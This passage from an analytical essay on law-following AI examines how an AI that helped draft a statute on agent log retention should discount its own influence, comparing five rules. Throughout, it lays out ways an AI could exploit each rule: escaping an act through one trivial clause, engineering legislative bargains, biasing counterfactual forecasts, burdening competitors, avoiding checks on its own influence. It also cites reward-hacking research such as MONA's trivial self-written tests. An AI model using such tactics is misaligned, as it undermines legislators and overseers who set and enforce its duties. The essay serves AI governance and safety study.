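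The same thing could happen with s1. Suppose a member drafted a narrower exemption, for supervised systems that never handle money, and dropped it because s1 made it unnecessary. If the AI disregards s1 and applies the old definition, it has neither exemption.

Gorod also points out that legislatures are often slow to repair such gaps, and that the coalition behind the original law may no longer exist. After an AI discounts a law, the legislature has even less reason to act. Section 2 still applies to everyone else, so few members would spend time on a new bill to give one AI an 18-month period.

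It is hard to find out what the law would have been without the AI's influence. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in *Barr* that courts "are not well equipped to imaginatively reconstruct a prior Congress's hypothetical intent" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Traditional Severability Principles in Barr v. AAPC*). An AI might do better, because it could read every draft and speech. But it would be making predictions about its own duties, and nobody could check them because the legislature never voted on the hypothetical law.

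Even a good prediction would not give the AI a single answer. Suppose it correctly estimates these probabilities for what the legislature would have done without its proposal:

| Retention period | Probability |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 45% |
| 18 months | 35% |
| 12 months | 20% |

The most likely period is 24 months. The median is 18, because there is a 55% chance of 18 or less and an 80% chance of 18 or more. The average is 0.45 × 24 + 0.35 × 18 + 0.20 × 12 = 19.5 months, which no legislator would have proposed. The AI would have to choose among these methods, and it couldn't do so from the probabilities alone.

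Another problem with counterfactual law is that no legislature enacted it. A law-following AI is supposed to follow enacted rules, so if it adopted the 18-month period, it would be following its own forecast instead.

It therefore seems better to use the counterfactual only to decide whether to discount s2, as the test adapted from *Hunter v. Underwood* does. An AI that discounts s2 then goes back to 24 months. This is a little unfair to the AI's users when the evidence points to 18 months. But a legislature has enacted both 12 and 24, and legislators who want 18 can still vote for it.

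### When the older law no longer fits

Going back to older law is harder if other laws have changed since. Suppose the old rule required agents to send copies of their logs to a registry that no longer exists. The AI can't send the copies, but it can still keep the logs for 24 months and show them to the inspectors created by s4.

A newer duty may also conflict with the older one. Suppose that, after the example act, the legislature passes a privacy law without any help from the AI, requiring agents to delete their logs after 18 months. The AI can't follow both this law and the old 24-month rule. The privacy law takes priority because it is valid and the AI had no influence on it. If the older period is f months, the minimum now in force is s and the newer maximum is c, the AI should keep its logs for max(s, min(f, c)) months. Here that is max(12, min(24, 18)) = 18, the same period as before,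 except that an enacted law now sets it.

The hardest case is when the AI could obey the older law but that law is clearly worse. Perhaps the logs include recordings of medical conversations, and the AI proposed keeping them for a shorter period because thieves kept stealing them. If the AI goes back to 24 months, it puts patients at risk to avoid benefiting from its own influence. But it can't simply decide that the new law is better, because an AI that had lobbied for selfish reasons could reach the same conclusion.

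The AI should explain the problem to someone who has authority over it and doesn't share its interest in keeping fewer logs, such as the inspectorate. While it waits for an answer, the AI can encrypt the old recordings and restrict access to them. This doesn't remove the risk of theft, but the AI can still delete the recordings later, and it couldn't recover them if it deleted them now.

### When there is no earlier law

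If no statute defined "agent" before s1, an AI that disregarded s1 would have to give the word its ordinary meaning. That meaning could cover many simple programs, so s3 might apply to far more systems than legislators voted to cover. But the AI has to decide only whether it is an agent itself, and a system that sends messages and makes payments for people is an agent in any ordinary sense, whether or not another AI supervises it. The uncertainty is therefore a problem only for borderline software.

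If the AI helped to create a permission where no statute existed, it can usually rely on more general law. Suppose it proposed a clause that lets AI agents sign contracts worth up to $500 without asking their users. Without that clause, the ordinary law of contract and agency would determine whether the AI had authority to sign for its user. The AI can therefore disregard the clause and ask the user first.

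New duties are harder to deal with. Suppose there had been no law on logs, the AI proposed a 6-month minimum, and the committee raised it to 12 months. Discounting s2 would leave the AI with no duty to keep logs, because there is no earlier duty to return to. But s2 is valid law, so the AI has to keep them for 12 months anyway, and discounting makes no difference.

That is a good result if the legislature would otherwise have done nothing. But members may have been about to require 24 months and accepted a shorter period because the AI offered them a finished draft. In that case the AI weakened the law, although a comparison with earlier law would suggest the opposite. Companies that expect regulation have the same reason to propose a mild rule before anyone proposes a strict one.

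Only a counterfactual comparison could reveal this kind of influence, and that comparison would be too uncertain to supply a replacement. A legislature that suspected the problem could write a fallback provision. Otherwise, the best available substitute may be whatever the AI was already doing. For example, if its developer already had a policy of keeping logs for 24 months when the AI made its proposal, the AI could continue to follow that policy. A company's policy lacks the authority of a statute, but at least the AI would not be choosing the retention period after learning what the legislature had decided.

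## Which unit should be disregarded, and how could an AI exploit each choice?

A complete rule for discounting specifies what the AI disregards and which law it follows instead. There are five plausible ones:

- Under the whole-act rule, an AI that influenced any part of an act disregards all of it and follows the law as it stood before.
- Under the provision rule, the AI disregards only the influenced provisions, which in the example act are s1 and s2.
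- Under the application rule, it disregards an influenced provision only in situations where the provision would relax the AI's own duties.
- Under the counterfactual rule, it follows the law that the legislature would have passed without the AI's influence.
- Under the stricter-of-two rule, it compares the law with and without its influence and follows whichever demands more.

For the AI that proposed s1 and s2 and works under another AI's supervision, they give these results:

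| Rule | Keep action logs | Report incidents | Answer inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole act | 24 months | No | No |
| Provision | 24 months | Yes, if the old definition of "agent" returns | Yes, if the old definition of "agent" returns |
| Application | 24 months | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual | 24 months | Yes | No |
| Stricter of two | 24 months | Yes | Yes |

All five rules also bring back human approval for payments above $1,000. They differ only on the duties that humans added.

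Under the counterfactual rule, the AI doesn't answer inspectors. Legislators added s4 in exchange for votes for s2, so without the AI there would have been no s2 and therefore no s4. This result also assumes that the incident-reporting bill would have passed anyway. The provision rule works here only because the AI can fall back on an older definition of "agent". The application rule doesn't need an older definition, since s1 still defines "agent" and the AI refuses only its own exemption.

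Even the stricter-of-two rule needs a unit, because its result depends on whether the AI compares the two bodies of law as wholes or provision by provision. In the enacted law, s1 excuses the AI from answering inspectors, and the counterfactual law has no inspectors. If the AI compared the two as wholes, it would therefore owe inspectors nothing. If it compares them provision by provision, it picks the old definition over s1 and an inspectorate over none, so it has to answer inspectors. The table assumes the provision-by-provision comparison, because otherwise the AI could use its own exemption to avoid a duty that humans added.

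### Escaping an act with one clause

The whole-act rule is the easiest to apply because nobody has to trace individual clauses or guess what legislators traded for what. But it gives an AI an easy way to avoid a statute it would rather not follow. Suppose a legislature is about to pass a strict act on AI agents. The AI sensibly suggests defining "month" as a calendar month, and the committee agrees. The rule then lets the AI disregard the entire act, even though it never persuaded anyone to weaken it.

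People could do the same. A company that runs AI agents could have one draft a technical amendment and pass it to a friendly legislator. If the rule counts influence by model, a clause drafted by one copy would free every other copy from the statute. Kolt expects agents in many roles to run on a handful of base models, so a single clause might free a large share of all agents.

Designers could require the AI to obey any valid law that binds it, whatever else it disregards. Every discounting rule needs this legal floor, since without it an AI would break the law whenever it discounted a duty. The floor defeats the calendar-month trick if the act covers the AI. It doesn't help with the example act, because s1 exempts the AI from the new duties. Under the whole-act rule, the AI also disregards those duties because it influenced s1, so it doesn't take them on voluntarily.

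### Definitions, bargains and exchanged exemptions

The provision rule makes duties harder to escape, because the AI has to influence every duty it wants to avoid. That might still take little effort. If the AI suggested a deadline of 71 hours instead of 72 in s3, legislators might well accept, and s3 would become an influenced provision. The AI would then disregard s3 and follow the old law, which had no duty to report incidents. The legal floor prevents this only if the AI is not exempt.

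All the duties in a new act may depend on one definition. If an AI wrote that definition and there is no older law to apply instead, it could disregard the definition and argue that none of the duties applies.

An AI could also exploit bargains. Suppose it wants a shorter retention period. Instead of asking for one, it drafts a provision creating an inspectorate for legislators who want inspectors, expecting other legislators to demand shorter retention in return for their votes. Only the inspectorate provision then counts as influenced, because humans proposed the shorter period. Under the provision rule, the AI would accept the shorter period and, unless the legal floor applied, ignore the inspectors. A broader test could also count as influenced every provision whose enactment depended on the AI, but the AI would then have to reconstruct the bargain, usually with very little evidence.

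The AI could even exploit severability clauses, by proposing an inseverability clause under which s3 does not apply to any agent that disregards s1. It should disregard that clause too, but standard clauses are hard to trace, so it might fail to recognise its own wording and so treat the clause as ordinary law.

The application rule defeats most of these methods. The AI disregards an influenced provision only where doing so makes its own duties heavier, so it gains nothing by editing s3 or defining "agent". It can still benefit from a bargain or an exchange of favours. If one AI proposes an exemption for agents that write software and another proposes one for agents that make payments, each may benefit from a clause it did not influence. Designers could make each AI treat other AIs' influence as its own, but as AI drafting becomes routine, each would then have to disregard most new relaxations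 of the law.

The AI's user also keeps any advantage from the statute, because the disregard rule covers only the AI's own duties. A company whose AI lobbied for a 12-month log retention period can delete its other agents' logs on the new schedule.

### Predictions that the AI supplies

In principle, an AI can't manipulate the counterfactual rule, because its actions don't change what would have happened without them. In practice, someone has to predict what would have happened, and that predictor may well be the AI itself.

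A small error in the AI's estimate can change the answer. In the earlier example, 24 months had a probability of 45% and 18 months had 35%. If the AI follows the most likely period, moving 6 percentage points from 24 months to 18 would change the answer to 18 months, which would then lead by 41% to 39%. Nobody could show that the estimate was wrong by so little. The AI could make this error without being dishonest. If its training rewarded it for using few resources, it may have learned to favour predictions that save storage.

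The counterfactual rule also fails when two AIs make the same proposal. Each can truthfully say that the legislature would have enacted the 12-month period without its proposal, because the other AI had proposed it too. Both then accept the shorter period, although legislators would not have adopted it without AI. Removing the influence of all AI systems at once would solve this, but it requires predicting what a legislature that uses no AI would do, which gets harder as fewer legislatures work that way.

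### When neither law is stricter

Following the stricter of two laws means doing only what both allow. The old law lets the AI delete a log once it is 24 months old, and s2 lets it do so at 12 months. Both allow deletion only from 24 months, so the AI gains nothing from having proposed s2.

Now suppose the AI also helped to pass a privacy law that requires agents to delete their logs within 12 months. This conflicts with the requirement to keep them for at least 24 months. The privacy law is valid, so the AI must obey it and use the shorter period. An AI that wanted to keep fewer logs would therefore do better to propose a duty to delete them than a permission to do so. The AI could offer the logs to the inspectorate before the deadline, but only if the privacy law allowed the transfer.

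An AI can also propose heavier duties to burden its developer's competitors. If the developer already stores logs for five years at little cost, the AI might propose a five-year minimum that smaller companies can't meet. The stricter-of-two rule doesn't prevent this, because the enacted law is the stricter one. No other form of discounting prevents it either, since discounting changes only the duties of the AI that does it.

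Nobody can be sure what the law would have said without the AI's influence, so the AI would usually have to compare the enacted law with the older text. This can hold it to outdated duties. Each time it helps revise a law, it must keep following the strictest version so far, even if legislators would have dropped a pointless requirement without its help.

### Conditions under which influence does not pay

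*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar problem in reinforcement learning. The agent in the paper learns its reward function, the formula that scores outcomes, while already trying to score well. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, and the child accepts the first answer it hears.

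If both parents are certain to agree, asking one of them only tells the child something already settled. If the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. A learning process that the agent can steer in this way is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues define two better kinds of process:

- A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever plan it follows. If e(h) is the average reward function after a history h, then Σ P(h | π) e(h), summed over histories, has the same value for every plan π.
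- A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function, and the agent's history is only evidence of those facts. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

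These definitions can be applied to an AI's legal duties, although they were not written for legislation. An AI that follows whatever law is in force has a riggable standard, because it can lobby for lighter duties. The whole-act and provision rules are riggable too, because the AI can choose between the new law and the old one by contributing a clause or holding back, much as the child chooses a parent.

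Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, which they explain with a reward function in an envelope. The agent cannot influence the function if someone wrote it an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write it itself. Under the remedy, the agent must maximise the function that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but that reveals nothing about what the message would otherwise have been. The three cases correspond to old law, the law in force and counterfactual law.

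The stricter-of-two rule has the weaker but useful property that an AI can increase its own duties but can't reduce them below what they would be if it did nothing. Let L(a) be the number of months for which the enacted law makes the AI keep its logs after it takes action a, and let c be the number under counterfactual law. The rule requires the AI to keep its logs for max(L(a), c) months. If the AI does nothing, L(a) = c, so the requirement is c months, and any other action leaves the requirement at c months or more.

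| Rule | Can lobbying lighten the AI's duties? | Is the AI's standard uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole act | Yes, with any clause in a strict act | No |
| Provision | Yes, one provision at a time | No |
| Application | Yes, through bargains or by heading off a stricter law | No |
| Counterfactual | No, if the prediction is right | Yes, if the prediction is right |
| Stricter of two | No, if the prediction is right and duties don't conflict | No, because lobbying can make duties heavier |

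If the AI uses the older text in place of c, this guarantee disappears. Suppose the old law requires the AI to keep its logs for 24 months, the legislature is about to require 36, and the AI persuades it to settle for 30. The AI then has to keep its logs for 30 months, which is longer than under the old law but shorter than if it hadn't lobbied.

Even a perfect prediction would not give a law-abiding AI an uninfluenceable standard, because the legal floor requires it to obey new duties that bind it, including any it proposed. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conclude that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Yet designers are drawn to law partly because legislatures can change it, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to keep track of those changes.

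One of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations also suggests that an AI may have a reason not to investigate its own influence. They put the child on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and the parents elsewhere. When both parents would have recommended medicine, the ordinary agent learned not to ask them. Until it asked, it gave the two careers equal weight, so it went directly to the money. It scored 4.9 by its own standard but −0.1 by the correct one. A counterfactual agent, whose standard was what the mother would say if asked, scored 0.9. An AI whose duties depend on what it discovers about its influence has the same reason not to investigate. If it never checks the drafting logs for s2, it can go on treating 12 months as the rule.

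### Removing the reason to lobby

Another approach is to train the AI so that it has no reason to seek lighter duties. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a method for this. The method concerns "delicate state", a part of the world where good outcomes are hard to specify and which an agent could easily harm by deliberate manipulation. People's political beliefs are one example, and the law seems to be another.

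An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove the path by calculating the reward as if the delicate state had developed the way it would under some default action. In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing in it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the modified objective takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

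If designers treated the law as delicate state, the AI would assume the period was still 24 months when it assessed a plan to lobby for a cut to 12 months and then save on storage, so the lobbying would gain it nothing. If legislators later shortened the period, the AI could follow the new law like everyone else, and nobody would have to decide how much of the act to disregard.

The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a simulated recommender system. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Legislators who get most of their research from AI may be in a similar position. The law could drift towards what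 AI systems tend to suggest, even though no system has an incentive to change it.

Designers also need a default for comparison. The most principled choice is to simulate how the delicate state would have developed under a trustworthy policy, which for legislation means predicting what the law would have been under that policy. A cruder choice is to freeze the state at its present value, which for legislation means falling back on the old law. In the recommender simulation, freezing worked almost as well. This mildly supports using older law, but the simulation had ten types of user and was much simpler than a legislature.

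A later method, described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), deals with agents that help to set the standard for their own work. The researchers had a language model write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. Under MONA, the model was rewarded at each step only for that step and for how useful an overseer estimated it would be later. It did not learn to write trivial tests, and its code did better on the hidden ones.

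An AI drafting s2 is much like the model writing its tests. Under MONA, designers would reward the draft according to an overseer's opinion of it, and the AI would get no credit for the storage it saved a year later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer, so it might write a misleading memo on storage costs. MONA can also fail if the overseer's approval depends on observed results, and it may reduce performance because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

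*The Veto Variable*, a 2026 preprint on when agents have reason to interfere with human control, mentions two designs from earlier research that remove the incentive to tamper with rewards. An agent can judge its plans by its current reward function or by a counterfactual one. If the first design were applied to law, an agent would count a plan to repeal a rule and then do what it prohibited as a plan to break the rule.

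*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for an AI that can change the human preferences it is supposed to satisfy, and finds that all of them may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Discounting involves a similar trade-off. The provision rule leaves loopholes, while the stricter-of-two rule can hold an AI to duties that legislators had good reason to drop.

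### The case against discounting

Many people who favour law-following AI might reject all five rules, because discounting weakens the advantages law has over moral values as a guide for AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list four such advantages: legitimacy, recognised sources, precision, and courts that can settle disputes.

When an AI discounts section 2, it gives no effect to a decision by elected legislators. It also consults drafting logs and committee papers, which are not sources of law. Section 2 sets a precise 12-month period, but the AI's duty then depends on a disputed question about who influenced whom. A court can decide what section 2 means, but ordinarily nobody can ask it to decide whether the AI should discount the section.

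Discounting also makes the law less general and less public. Kolt warns that rules AI agents adapt in real time would lack both qualities and amount to arbitrary power. Two agents doing the same job might keep their logs for different periods because one once advised a legislator. A customer who read the statute could not tell which period applied to their data.

These objections are strongest when discounting removes a duty, because an AI that ignores s3 on the ground that it influenced the act is deciding that a valid law should not restrain it. They are much weaker when the AI only adds to its duties. A company that keeps its records for longer than the law requires doesn't undermine the rule of law, although it may annoy customers who want their data deleted. This difference is a good reason to prefer the application or stricter-of-two rule.

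Designers also can't avoid every choice about how an AI follows the law. The workshop proceedings suggest that an AI probably shouldn't obey many laws perfectly, since people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support. Kolt and colleagues add that prosecutors and judges already exercise discretion over which laws take effect. But prosecutors and judges hold public office, and designers can make their choices publicly and in advance. So the objection to selection is most serious when an AI decides for itself, after a law has passed, whether that law counts.

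### Who should keep the list?

One reply to this objection is that someone other than the AI should decide which laws it discounts. A human overseer or a court could publish a list of the influenced provisions, the models that influenced them and the older text each model should follow. Customers could then look up the AI's duties, and the AI would not be judging its own case. Kolt and colleagues propose registering AI models and disclosing which body of law each one follows, and this list could be part of such a register.

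Each body that could keep the list has disadvantages. The developer has the best records but gains from lighter duties. A court is more independent, but it is hard to see who could sue over an AI that lawfully deletes its logs. An agency such as the inspectorate could investigate without waiting for a lawsuit, but it would need staff, access to drafting records and a law giving it that power. Even checking only the laws that affect AI agents could take a lot of work.

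An outside list would also take time, and if the AI used the 12-month period while it waited, it might delete the logs that would have shown its influence. Keeping them for 24 months until the agency decided would be safer, if no other law required deletion. An outside list would also make the agency worth influencing, just as MONA's overseer is, because an AI that could not gain from persuading the legislature might still gain from persuading the people who keep the list.

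A sensible rule would let the AI take on new duties immediately but require an outside agency's approval before it dropped one. The agency would also handle conflicts between laws. For example, a privacy law that the AI proposed might require it to delete logs that the old law required it to keep. The AI would have to obey the privacy law until the agency or a court had legal authority to grant an exception.

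An AI could influence the discounting rule itself. Kolt points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which guides how its models behave, lists several Claude models among its authors, and that these models often supplied first drafts. If a document like that contained the discounting rule, the AI would have helped decide which parts of its own influence count. Humans should at least choose the rule, even if an AI helps with the wording.

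### Limiting AI's part in lawmaking

The other reply is to prevent the influence by limiting AI's role in lawmaking, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. If this worked, the AI could follow every enacted law in the ordinary way, and the objections to selection would disappear.

A complete ban would deprive legislators of AI help with research and with finding mistakes in drafts, and small offices might lose more than large ones that can hire staff. It would also be hard to enforce, because a legislator can put an AI's idea in their own words, and it wouldn't affect laws that AI systems have already influenced.

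A narrower limit could work like a conflict-of-interest rule. Kolt and colleagues want AI assistants that handle people's money to avoid conflicts of interest, as agents and fiduciaries must. An AI could likewise help with a bill on road repairs but refuse to propose changes to its own duties. It would answer factual questions about logs, disclosing its interest in the answer, and let others decide how long the logs must be kept.

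This would have prevented the AI from proposing s1 and s2, but it has drawbacks. AI systems may know things about log theft or storage that legislators need to hear. Many general laws, including those on privacy and contracts, also affect AI agents, so the AI would have to decide which laws count as involving its own interests. The rule might also affect people who have no such interests. A citizen who wanted help writing to a legislator about AI regulation would get less help than one writing about roads, and might have to find a human instead.
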